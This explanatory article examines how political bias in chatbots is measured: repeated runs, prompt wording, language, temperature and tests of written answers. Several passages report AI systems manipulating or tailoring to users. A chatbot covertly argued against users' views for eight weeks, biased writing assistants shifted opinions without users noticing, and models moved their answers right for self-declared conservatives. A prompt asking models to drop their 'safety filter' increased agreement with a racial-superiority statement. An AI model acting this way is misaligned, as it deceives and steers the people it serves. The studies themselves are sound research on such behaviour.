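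### Version changes and daily readings

In the audit, economic scores typically had a standard deviation of 0.39 points across identical runs. If two versions of a model each vary by that much, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 0.39 × √2 ≈ 0.55 points. The 95% margin is about ±1.1 points, so an apparent shift of a full point could be due to chance alone.

Hanna and Hanna ran the test enough times to establish that Grok 4.2 scored closer to the centre of the map than Grok 4.1, with highly significant differences on both axes. On the statement that the rich are too highly taxed, Grok 4.1 answered "strongly disagree" all 20 times and Grok 4.2 answered "agree" all 20 times, so a single run of each would have shown the change on that statement. The cause of the change is unknown. Grok 4.1 was in "auto" mode, so the results under its name may come from more than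 one model.

Repeating a test within each study does not explain why two studies differ. Hanna and Hanna could not distinguish Grok 4.1 from DeepSeek on the economic axis, but in the audit's wording experiment, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8.7 points to the right of DeepSeek V3.2. Noise of a few tenths of a point is too small to explain the disagreement. The studies used different languages and prompts, and they may have tested different variants of Grok.

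TrackingAI, a website created by the television producer Maxim Lott, gives chatbots the Political Compass Test every day. Lott says Rozado's early tests inspired it, and argues that daily testing is useful because models "change their answers constantly". Model updates cause some of that change, but some would occur without them. With the typical noise from the audit, about 5% of comparisons between two days would differ by more than 1.1 points on the economic axis by chance. One comparison a day would produce about 18 such false alarms a year for each chatbot.

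Lott's site also offers monthly and moving averages, which are much steadier than the daily scores. With 30 independent daily runs, the 95% margin for a difference between two monthly averages is about ±0.2 points, which is accurate enough to reveal fairly small updates. The averages are better than daily scores for measuring the size of an update, but they blur its timing. If a developer changes a model halfway through a month and its score jumps by 1 point, that month's average moves by only half a point. A 30-day moving average turns the same jump into a month-long slope, which could look like slow drift.

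The treatment of refusals complicates both views. If a chatbot declines to answer a statement, Lott's site asks again, up to ten times. If it still declines, the site marks the refusal but scores the chatbot's most recent earlier answer. This keeps the series complete but makes the scores look steadier than the chatbot's current answers. If a new version refuses ten statements that the old version answered, its score will include ten of the old version's answers, and the chatbot could stay in the same place on the map even though its behaviour had changed considerably.

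A researcher can distinguish the effect of an update from random variation between runs by testing the old and new versions on the same days, with the same prompt, enough times to estimate how much each version's results vary. The researcher has to do this before the developer withdraws the old version.

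## Three hundred versions of the same test and the limits of repetition

Repeating a test with the same prompt makes the average more precise but doesn't remove any error that the prompt causes. In September 2026, Debevc and colleagues estimated the size of that error by giving the Political Compass Test to eight open models in 300 versions, which differed in language, instructions, answer format and order of options. The larger models still leaned left-libertarian on average, but their scores changed from version to version. The smallest model scored at the centre because its answers had no detectable connection to the statements.

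### Recovering the hidden scoring

To score so many tests, the researchers first needed the point values that the makers of the Political Compass keep secret. They filled in 372 questionnaires at random, submitted them to the website and recorded the two scores it returned for each.

A score is a sum of points, so each completed questionnaire gives one equation per axis. Four options for each of 62 statements make 248 unknown point values. The equations determine only the distances between the options of each statement, because adding 0.1 to all four options of one statement and subtracting 0.1 from all four options of another changes nobody's score. Those distances are all scoring requires. The researchers then simplified the problem, for example where a statement's options were evenly spaced, until 50 unknowns remained on the economic axis and 112 on the social axis.

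They estimated these values from 322 questionnaires and used them to predict the scores of the other 50. The typical error was about 0.003 points on a 20-point scale, far too small to affect any result about a model.

In the reconstruction, 18 statements count on the economic axis, 43 on the social axis and one on neither. That one concerns restrictions on the ability of "predator multinationals" to create monopolies. When the researchers changed its answer on the website, both scores stayed the same. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) had used an earlier reconstruction with 17 economic and 45 social statements.

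There are fewer economic statements, but their heavier weights make up for it. On each axis, the number of statements times the average distance between their extreme options is about 20 points (18 × 1.11 and 43 × 0.47), which is the full length of the axis.

The point values also explain the size of the scores Debevc and colleagues report, (0, +4.36), for a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree". The economic score is zero because agreement counts as right-wing on nine economic statements and left-wing on the other nine. The social statements split 31 to 12, a difference of 19, and 19 times half of 0.47 is about 4.5, close to the reported 4.36.

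The plus sign is doubtful, though. Törnberg and Schimmel classified the statements by hand and found that agreement points to the right on 25 of the social statements and to the left on only 10. For example, rejecting the claim that sex outside marriage is usually immoral moves the score toward the libertarian end. By this count, a model that always strongly disagreed would score about −4.36, and one that always strongly agreed would score about +4.36. If so, a habit of rejecting statements could make a model look libertarian for no political reason. Gurgurov and colleagues found that all seven of their models disagreed slightly more often than they agreed, so this could affect actual test results.

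### Reading the probabilities instead of rerunning the test

Debevc and colleagues scored each statement from the probabilities of the four answer labels, without drawing an answer. In an invented example, the four answers to an economic statement are worth −0.5, −0.2, +0.2 and +0.5 points, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the model's probabilities are 10%, 20%, 60% and 10%. The average contribution is

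$$0.1(-0.5) + 0.2(-0.2) + 0.6(0.2) + 0.1(0.5) = 0.08$$

The average over many reruns of that question would converge on the same 0.08 points. The probabilities also give the spread between runs, here a standard deviation of about 0.27 points. Since every statement has its own prompt, adding up the averages and variances of all the statements gives the average and variance for the whole test.

This keeps the computing time low. The main experiment took about 40 hours on graphics processors. A smaller experiment in which the models wrote out their answers took about 672 hours, even though it covered only English.

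However, the option label a model rates most probable may not match the answer it would write. *Look at the Text* (2024) shows a case in which the chat version of Llama 2 7B favoured one option by its first-token probabilities but chose another in its written answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports such mismatches on questions from opinion surveys. Reading probabilities therefore removes sampling noise for one way of asking a question, but the result may differ from the answers a chat user receives.

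### How the versions differed

The researchers tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3, from 4 to 32 billion. They varied six features of the prompt.

| Feature | Variants |
|---|---|
| Language | 14, including English, Slovenian and Persian |
| Introductory note | None in half the versions, otherwise one of five |
| Instruction | Five phrasings |
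| Layout | Question first or options first |
| Answer labels | Capital letters, small letters, or numbers starting at 1 or 0 |
| Order of options and labels | Four arrangements |

These features allow 13,440 combinations, and 300 is about 2% of them. The researchers chose the 300 by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a small sample evenly over the variants of each feature, so each language appeared about 21 times, each instruction about 60 times and each type of label about 75 times. These counts are enough to estimate the average effect of each feature, but not to show whether, for example, numbered labels matter more in Persian than in French.

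The researchers tested every model at three levels of numerical precision, because many users run compressed copies with rounded parameters. That gave 900 results for each model with no political role assigned. In further tests, they told the models to answer as a centrist or as a supporter of one of the four quadrants. In the larger models, compression had the smallest effect of all the features.

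### What more runs can and cannot reduce

The law of total variance splits the variance of a score into the average variance between runs of the same version, which Debevc and colleagues call response entropy, and the variance between the long-run averages of different versions, which they call prompt sensitivity. They then divide prompt sensitivity into the parts due to language, instructions and the other features, plus a remainder that no single feature explains.

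If a researcher spreads $n$ runs evenly over $m$ randomly chosen wordings, the standard error of the overall average is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{wording}}^2}{m}}$$

The following figures are invented. They are based on an assumed standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs of the same wording and 0.8 points between the averages of different wordings.

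| Runs | Wordings | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | √(0.25 + 0.64) | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1 | √(0.0025 + 0.64) | 0.80 |
| 100 | 10 | √(0.0025 + 0.064) | 0.26 |
| 100 | 100 | √(0.0025 + 0.0064) | 0.09 |

Running one wording a hundred times is hardly better than running it once, and even ten thousand runs would leave an error of 0.80. The researcher would not notice, because the usual formula counts only the scatter between runs. For a hundred runs it gives a standard error of 0.05, which is sixteen times too small. If each of the hundred runs uses a new wording, the error falls to 0.09.

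Repetition also leaves in place variation from sources other than wording. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same law to the choice of questions, and *Brittlebench* (2026) separates the effects of questions, prompts and runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that averaging over more questions, prompts and runs reduces the errors they cause, but the effects of the temperature setting and the scoring method shrink only if the researcher varies them too. A researcher who does not vary them should report how much the result depends on them.

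An average over many wordings also depends on which wordings the researchers wrote. In one of the five introductory notes, they told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In the chat experiment, Debevc and colleagues found that this note moved the social score toward the authoritarian end for every model, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. Agreement with the statement about racial superiority rose by 1.32 steps on the four-step answer scale. If one version in ten contains a note that moves the score by 2 points, the overall average moves by 0.2 points, and drawing more versions from the same list doesn't remove this shift.

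### Why temperature zero is no cure

Setting the temperature to zero removes the variance between runs, but Debevc and colleagues found that the total variation hardly fell. They calculated scores for their four largest models at temperatures from 0 to 2. As the temperature fell, the scores varied less between runs but more between versions of the prompt.

In a second invented example, a model has a 55% chance of agreeing with a statement under one wording and a 45% chance under another. Agreement counts as +1 and disagreement as −1.

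| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average under the first wording | +0.1 | +1 |
| Average under the second wording | −0.1 | −1 |
| Variance between runs | 0.99 | 0 |
| Variance between wordings | 0.01 | 1 |
| Total variance | 1 | 1 |

The total variance is the same at both temperatures, but at zero all of it comes from the wording.

The effect was much stronger in Qwen than in Gemma. Gemma's results were nearly the same at all temperatures, which suggests that its probabilities were already concentrated on one answer to most statements. A study at temperature zero can therefore be reasonably reliable for one model family and misleading for another.

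The researchers recommend temperature 1, partly because they say it maximises the measured differences between political roles. Their results contradict this, since those differences shrank steadily as the temperature rose. A better argument for temperature 1 is that it leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, so a close choice between two answers still looks close.

### When a central score is noise

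Debevc and colleagues checked whether a central score reflects moderate answers. They took each model's most probable answer to every statement and counted how often it fell on the left or libertarian side and how often it was one of the two "strongly" options.

A model that ignores the statements scores 50% on direction. For the social axis, the researchers averaged separately over the statements where agreeing is authoritarian and those where agreeing is libertarian, so a model that always disagrees also scores 50%.

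| Model | Economic answers on the left | Social answers on the libertarian side | Economic answers on the left when told to be left-libertarian | Strong economic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 57% | 57% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 65% | 78% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 70% | 84% | 61% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 55% | 55% | 56% | 58% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59% | 60% | 60% | 56% |
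| Qwen 3 14B | 65% | 64% | 74% | 74% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67% | 69% | 79% | 67% |

Gemma 3 1B is at the centre of the map, but it picked a "strongly" option on about four in five economic statements, which a centrist would not do. Its direction stayed at 50% whichever political role it received, so its position on the map contains no information about its politics.

The 4-billion-parameter models and Qwen 3 8B are harder to judge. They leaned slightly left without an assigned role, but telling them to be left-libertarian raised their share of left-wing economic answers by only about a percentage point. Their scores without a role are therefore weak evidence that their views are mild.

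The four largest models did answer differently depending on the role. Gemma 3 12B, for example, averaged −2.73 on the economic axis without a role, −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire capitalism. The test can evidently detect different politics in this model, so the model's left lean without a role deserves to be taken seriously. A habit of disagreeing would produce 50% libertarian answers, so it can't explain the 70% from Gemma 3 27B either.

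These results complicate the finding that larger models lean further left. Gurgurov and colleagues found this pattern in all three families they tested. The smaller of two Aya Expanse models landed in several quadrants depending on the language, while nearly all of the larger model's results fell in the left-libertarian quadrant. The item-level results of Debevc and colleagues suggest that inconsistent answers explain at least part of the pattern for the smallest models, but they can't show how far left a small model would score if it answered consistently.

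A model's score can also move toward the centre when the model keeps most of its positions but states them more mildly. Gemma 3 27B did this when the researchers told it to answer as a centrist. The share of its economic answers that were strong fell from 61% to 21%, while the share of its economic answers on the left fell only from 71% to 64%. Its social answers were as libertarian as before.

### The same test in other languages

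Language was among the features that moved the scores most, often by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. Slovenian and Bulgarian shifted scores about as much as French and German did, so Debevc and colleagues found no simple divide between widely spoken and less common languages. The political roles mostly kept their relative positions in every language, so the researchers attribute the shifts to translation and to differences in how models process each language, and don't conclude that a model adopts the politics of a language's speakers.

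Shifts between two particular languages can be larger. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the official English, Spanish and French versions of the test to five models. They put each statement in a separate request and ran each version four times at a temperature of 0.5. These are the average economic scores.

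| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

All the models stayed left of centre on the economic axis, but their order changed with the language. Mistral Large was the least left-wing of the five in English and the most left-wing in Spanish. Of the ten possible pairs of models, four or five reversed order between English and another language, depending on the language and the axis. Some of those pairs were already too close to rank.

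Sampling noise can't explain the larger shifts. Mistral Large scored 1.72 points further left in Spanish than in English, and the standard deviation of that difference across the four runs was only 0.24. More runs would have measured both scores more precisely, but they wouldn't have closed the gap.

Poor translation could explain the shifts between languages, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues translated the English test again with DeepL, a translation program. The new Spanish text differed from the official one on 55 of 62 statements. Of the 13 clearest shifts, 12 kept their direction and remained clear. The exception was Mistral Large's shift in Spanish, which fell to 1.19 points, making the model the second most left-wing instead of the first.

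Rewording had a larger effect. The researchers translated each version into German and back, which changed most of the sentences but roughly kept their meaning. GPT-3.5's shift of 2.13 points to the right in Spanish then disappeared. In English alone, the rewording moved four models' economic scores 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right. The researchers collected these answers in separate sessions, so other changes may have contributed, but the result suggests that rephrasing the statements can matter as much as changing the language. Scores on the IDRlabs coordinates test also differed between languages, but often for different models or in different directions.

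Gurgurov and colleagues compared all 91 pairs of their 14 languages. The larger Aya Expanse model's social scores differed significantly in 53 pairs, while Qwen 3 8B's differed in only 16. The larger models' scores were closer together in most languages, but they also varied less between phrasings, which makes a small gap easier to detect. More significant differences therefore don't mean that language shifts larger models further.

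Not every study finds that language has much effect. In a 2026 paper cited by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, Weeber, Ceron and Padó put 239 statements from party questionnaires to six models in five Western European languages and found very few significant differences. Those six were the only models out of 15 that had passed a consistency test, and the screening may have removed the ones most sensitive to language.

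Separate results for each language are more useful than an average for describing a model to its users. Someone who asks GPT-5.2 a question in French gets its French answer, not an average across 14 languages.

### Reasoning before the answer

In the chat experiment, the models first wrote a free answer in English and then chose the option that matched it. Qwen 3 can do this with its "thinking" mode on or off. When the mode is on, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Debevc and colleagues compared the two settings for four sizes of Qwen, testing each size in five political roles and with no role.

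With thinking on, the scores varied less between prompts. The spread was smaller in all 24 comparisons on the social axis, typically by 44%, and in 16 on the economic axis. The scores also moved, so turning thinking on does not just measure the same position more precisely. Economic scores shifted 0.33 points to the left on average, with a 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.56. One model's social scores moved in the opposite direction from those of the other three.

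The reasoning itself may not be the cause, because the researchers used the recommended settings for each mode, which differ in temperature, how many unlikely tokens the software discards, and maximum answer length.

The comparison between written answers and directly read probabilities is weaker still, because only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the two experiments. That is too few to establish how far the direct method departs from ordinary chat. In thinking mode, written answers scored 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian than the probabilities did. Without thinking, the differences were about 0.7 points on each axis, and the true differences could be zero.

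### What the 300 versions left out

The study tested two families of open models, Gemma and Qwen, the largest with 32 billion parameters. It included none of the leading commercial systems of 2026. Its effect sizes may not carry over to other models, since even Gemma and Qwen reacted differently to temperature. Its general argument about repetition follows from the law of total variance, so it doesn't depend on the choice of models.

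All 300 versions also used the same 62 statements. The researchers varied the language and the text around the statements, but did not paraphrase the statements. In the experiment by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, paraphrasing moved economic scores by up to 2.5 points.

The three hundred versions also didn't vary who was asking. In the experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel, answers moved sharply to the right when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and repetition didn't remove the effect. They asked each model the main survey questions four times at temperature 1, and even in the noisiest condition, the scatter between repeats was only about a fifth of the shift. They also tried introductions without a political label, in which the user was a student with homework, an ordinary American or a retiree. On the 30 most divisive questions, these moved the answers less than a tenth as much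 as the conservative introduction did. A default score may therefore be a fair guide to what many users see when they don't state their politics, but a poor one for users who do.

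## Tests of written answers instead of questionnaire choices

All 300 versions of the Political Compass Test ended with a choice among four options. People mostly ask chatbots for explanations and texts, so researchers have also looked for a political lean in what models write. Two such tests from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In June, The Washington Post reported that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. In October, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced that OpenAI's model had mostly written neutral texts. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the length of the answers, the choice of questions and the meaning of "neutral".

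### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

For the Post's test in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) used 30 questions on American politics from an earlier academic study. The models had to answer in at most 30 words and at a ninth-grade level, roughly that of a 14-year-old. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The results for three models follow, partly as reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

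| Model | Only left-leaning | Both | Only right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Gemini | 7% | 93% | 0% |

GPT-5.5's 80% is 24 of the 30 questions. For example, its answers favoured abolishing the electoral college and raising taxes on the wealthy. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

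Schaul also asked every model each question five times to check for sampling noise. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model sorted these answers and agreed with the reporter's labels in 98% of cases. The shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable, so chance is unlikely to explain the 80%. But every repeat used the same instruction, so this check could not measure how much the instruction contributed to that figure.

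### Removing the word limit

The LessWrong forum post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* tested this by repeating the experiment and removing its restrictions one after another. The table shows how often each model gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instruction at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
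| No instruction, and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0.0% |

With the Post's full instruction, the replication gave results similar to the original, including 38.0% for Claude. The later drops are therefore due to the changed conditions, not different scoring.

Unlike the other rows, the last one changes the questions rather than the instruction. It keeps a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This removes, for example, the question of whether the United States should conquer new territories for their resources. The percentages are consistent with five answers to each of 30 questions, 19 of which remained. On the 11 discarded questions, GPT-5.5 must have given only the left-leaning side in about 36 of 55 answers, or 65%. Many of those answers are weak evidence of a left-wing lean, since most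 Republicans would give them too. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, and the Post's scoring counted this as balance.

Gemini had the same 30-word limit and still included both sides in 93% of its answers, so the limit does not fully explain GPT-5.5's one-sided answers either. GPT-5.5 usually gave only the left-leaning side when its answers had to be short. This is itself a form of political lean, although it affects only users who want very short answers.

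An answer can also mention both sides and still favour one. In the replication, two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescored the answers to the 19 remaining questions by stricter criteria. They rated 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's as showing at least some preference for the left. They classed most of GPT-5.5's left-of-centre answers as moderate, and only 10.5% of all its answers as solidly left. The two judges come from the same companies as the models they scored, so an independent panel would be more convincing. Still, the replication supports a modest left lean in GPT-5.5's ordinary answers, much weaker than the Post's 80% suggests.

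### Nearly 150,000 texts in Swedish

The Swedish study, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, used writing tasks such as policy briefs, speeches and social media captions. The researchers took 97 policy proposals from three Swedish party questionnaires and added ten statements of their own. They combined these 107 issues with 77 writing tasks from *IssueBench*, translated into Swedish, and put the results to six models:

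$$107 \times 77 \times 3 \times 6 = 148{,}302$$

The factor of three comes from the three framings of each request: one states no direction, one presents the proposal as a good idea and one presents it as a bad idea. Each model received each prompt once, at temperature zero, so the study covers a wide variety of requests but does not measure sampling noise.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts into six categories: only for the proposal, mostly for it, neutral, mostly against it, only against it, and refusal. The researchers have prepared 540 texts for two people to label independently, but that check is not finished. Until it is, the results depend on Flash's labels, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from the same family, was among the six tested.

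With the undirected requests, OpenAI's model wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 issues. Gemini did so on 43, Claude on 31 and Grok on nine. Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts supporting the proposal on 50 issues. No model mostly opposed any of the proposals.

That last result suggests a problem with the undirected requests. In the paper's example, the model has to write an argumentative essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro, which already asks for one side. The scores are consistent with this problem. Bruinsma and colleagues converted the labels to a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for). The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender, but also +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, as the most conservative parties want to do. A model that writes in favour of whatever the request proposes will support both left-wing and right-wing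 proposals, and can look centrist when a researcher compares it with the parties.

### The distance to the Swedish parties

Bruinsma and colleagues measured how far each model's scores were from the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats were the closest party to each of the six models, with average distances of 1.45 to 1.52 points. The Moderates, the conservative party of the then prime minister, were practically as close to Grok. After correction for multiple comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

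This is weaker evidence of neutrality than it seems. The party questionnaires had no neutral option, so every party position is −2, −1, +1 or +2. A model that scored zero on everything would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to the party with the mildest answers. All 48 distances in the study fall between 1.45 and 1.92. Neutral texts and a habit of supporting every proposal could both produce distances like these, whatever the model's politics. The study found no favourite party, but its measure might have missed one, so *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) is a stronger title than the data justify.

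The finding that Grok differs from the other models is firmer, because Grok moved in the conservative direction on proposals with opposite wording. It averaged −0.46 on the third legal gender and +1.92 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. A habit of supporting proposals can't explain both scores. Grok was also more favourable than the other models to deporting people with dual citizenship and to requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants.

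Even Grok's position depended on the writing task. On the third legal gender, 12 of its 77 texts supported the proposal, 25 were neutral, 37 opposed it and three were refusals. Weighting the texts by strength and leaving out the refusals gives

$$\frac{2(11) + 1(1) + 0(25) - 1(17) - 2(20)}{74} = -0.46$$

A user who asked for one of the 12 supportive texts would have seen no sign of the conservative average.

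### Why the two tests disagree

| | The Washington Post | Swedish study |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 30 on American politics | 107 on Swedish politics |
| Task | Answer in at most 30 words | Write a text of up to 1,024 tokens |
| Repetition | One answer scored by hand, with five repeats as a check | One text per prompt |
| Who sorted the texts | A reporter | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| What the labels record | Left-leaning or right-leaning arguments | Support for or opposition to a proposal |

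The replication provides direct evidence that the length of an answer affects its balance. Without the Post's instruction, GPT-5.5 presented both sides much more often, as OpenAI's model did in the longer Swedish texts. Findings on whether ChatGPT writes balanced answers therefore conflict largely because some tests used short answers and others used long ones.

The labels also measure different things. In the Swedish test, a text in favour of lower taxes and one in favour of a wealth tax both count as support, so the labels measure how one-sided a model's texts are but not which way they lean. The Post counted political direction, but it treated a brief mention of the other side as equal to a full argument. Gemini was far more balanced than GPT-5.5 in the Post's test, but OpenAI's model was neutral more often than Gemini in the Swedish test. The tests probably used different versions of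 the models, but the reversed order shows that one test's ranking does little to predict how models will handle another kind of request.

The country could matter too. The Post counted support for single-payer health care as left-leaning, but publicly funded care has broad support in Sweden. *IssueBench* used the same kind of writing tasks in English and found that ten models were all closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on a subset of American issues. Bruinsma and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to the political context. That is plausible, but the two studies also tested different models, and *IssueBench* compared them with voters while Bruinsma and colleagues compared them with parties.

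### Role-play under pressure

*PoliticsBench* puts models in a situation instead of asking for a text. Each of its 20 scenarios, on subjects such as the minimum wage or surveillance cameras, has four stages that press the model to weigh its loyalties, name what it would not give up and accept a cost. Three models then score the responses for ten values. Two of these judges, Grok 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also among the eight models tested, so they partly grade their own responses. Grok was the only model without a clear left lean. It averaged −7.81, slightly to the right, with a standard deviation of 30.83 over the 20 scenarios. The test of whether Grok differs from zero is

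$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{30.83}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 6.9, \qquad t = \frac{-7.81}{6.9} \approx -1.1$$

The average is only 1.1 standard errors from zero. If the true average were zero, chance would produce a result at least this far away about 27% of the time. The 95% interval runs from about −22 to +7, so Grok could lean clearly to the right or slightly to the left.

The standard deviation of 30.83 describes differences between scenarios, not between identical runs. Grok may take a firmly conservative position on one subject and a liberal one on another, and repeat both in every run. Running the same 20 scenarios again would not reduce that spread, but adding scenarios would make the average more precise.

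The paper also reports Grok's score inconsistently, as −22.7 in one place and −17.84 in another. With the same spread between scenarios, either score would differ significantly from zero.

Zero is a doubtful neutral point for this scale. The judges gave a deliberately balanced response a score of +15.5. The scoring formula makes this likely because it counts "nuanced pragmatism" as a left-wing value and "moral certainty" as a right-wing one. A response with the highest score for nuance, the lowest for certainty and a middle score for the other eight values would get +18.75 without taking a side. These two values account for about 14 of the 45 points between Claude and Grok in the paper's table of values, so part of the left lean that the benchmark records is a cautious style.

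The other seven models average about 25 to 39, still above the balanced response's +15.5, so style alone probably doesn't explain their lean. Grok's average is more than three standard errors to the right of that score. But the score comes from a single balanced response, and another one might have scored differently.

### Slant as users perceive it

The Post took its questions from a 2025 study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They showed ordinary Americans anonymous answers from different models side by side and asked about the answers' partisan slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations of 24 models on 30 topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views.

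Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. On average, the models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Models from Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, had the second-strongest perceived left slant. This is hard to reconcile with Grok's conservative texts in the Swedish study, but the later study tested a newer version and used different tasks.

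Democrats' agreement is the most persuasive part of the result, since they had less reason than Republicans to complain of a left-wing slant. The method also does not require researchers to decide which arguments are left-wing. However, the 180,126 evaluations are human judgments, not separate answers from the models, so their number makes the estimate of people's average impression more precise but does not show how much a model's answers vary.

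Hall acknowledges that people may see a correct answer as slanted and an incorrect one as neutral. This matters less for questions that are mainly about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty. An answer from one of Alibaba's models argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and people judged it left-leaning. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people saw less slant and rated the answers more highly. A short instruction can reduce a model's lean, just as the Post's instruction seems to have increased it.

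### The developers' own evaluations

AI companies have a commercial interest in appearing neutral. American companies have also had a political interest since July 2025, when an executive order sought to keep "woke" AI out of government use (Axios, *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, 2025). In October, OpenAI published its own evaluation, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which reported 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in the company's earlier models.

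In a summary reproduced by the Civic Tech Field Guide, OpenAI describes the models as nearly objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. The bias most often appeared as personal opinions, unequal coverage of the two sides, or language that inflamed the user's own. This definition of bias is closer to the everyday meaning than a questionnaire score is. But OpenAI chose the definition, the prompts and the earlier models used for comparison. The 30% reduction is relative, so it doesn't show how much bias remains, and the summary gives no margin of error for repeated runs.

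In November 2025, Anthropic published results from "Paired Prompts", a method that compares a model's replies to requests on the same topic from opposing political sides. In eWeek's account of the test, *Anthropic*, GPT-5 scored 89% for even-handedness and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. On a second measure, acknowledging opposing views, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 46%, Grok 4 scored 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 28%. The account gives one percentage per model and no spread between repeated runs, so a difference of a few points is hard to interpret.

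Anthropic released the prompts and the grading instructions, so outsiders can rerun the test and measure that spread. This is a better safeguard than a company's assurance, but the company still influences what the test covers.

Tests with paired requests can miss a lean, because a model can write equally good essays for both sides on demand and still favour one when the user requests neither. In the Swedish study, models followed instructions to support a proposal in 83–93% of cases and to oppose one in 97–99%, but the texts they wrote without a stated direction still differed considerably between models.

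### Whether a lean moves users

Experiments with deliberately biased models show that their output can influence people. University of Washington researchers had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions using ChatGPT, either unmodified or with an added liberal or conservative bias. Members of both parties who used a biased version tended to move toward its bias. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* summarises a study in which people's opinions moved in the direction of a writing assistant's bias. Most did not notice the bias, and warning them about it did not prevent the shift.

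Open argument can also be very effective. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers, mainly because the systems could supply more information quickly.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, left it largely to users whether a political conversation took place, whereas the researchers in all the experiments above made sure that one did. They built a working chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of a universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other participants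 used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

| Treatment | Shift in attitude | Equivalent shift in support | 95% interval for support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point | −1.6 to 3.7 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points | 16.9 to 24.9 |

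The 1-point shift is compatible with no effect. The more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect, but its 95% interval also extends to zero.

One reason for the small effect is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned a basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. Even for people whom the chatbot did try to persuade, Velez and colleagues estimate a shift of 0.068 standard deviations, only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Another reason is that the covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

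The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect right afterwards, before it could fade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which could have made them more guarded throughout.

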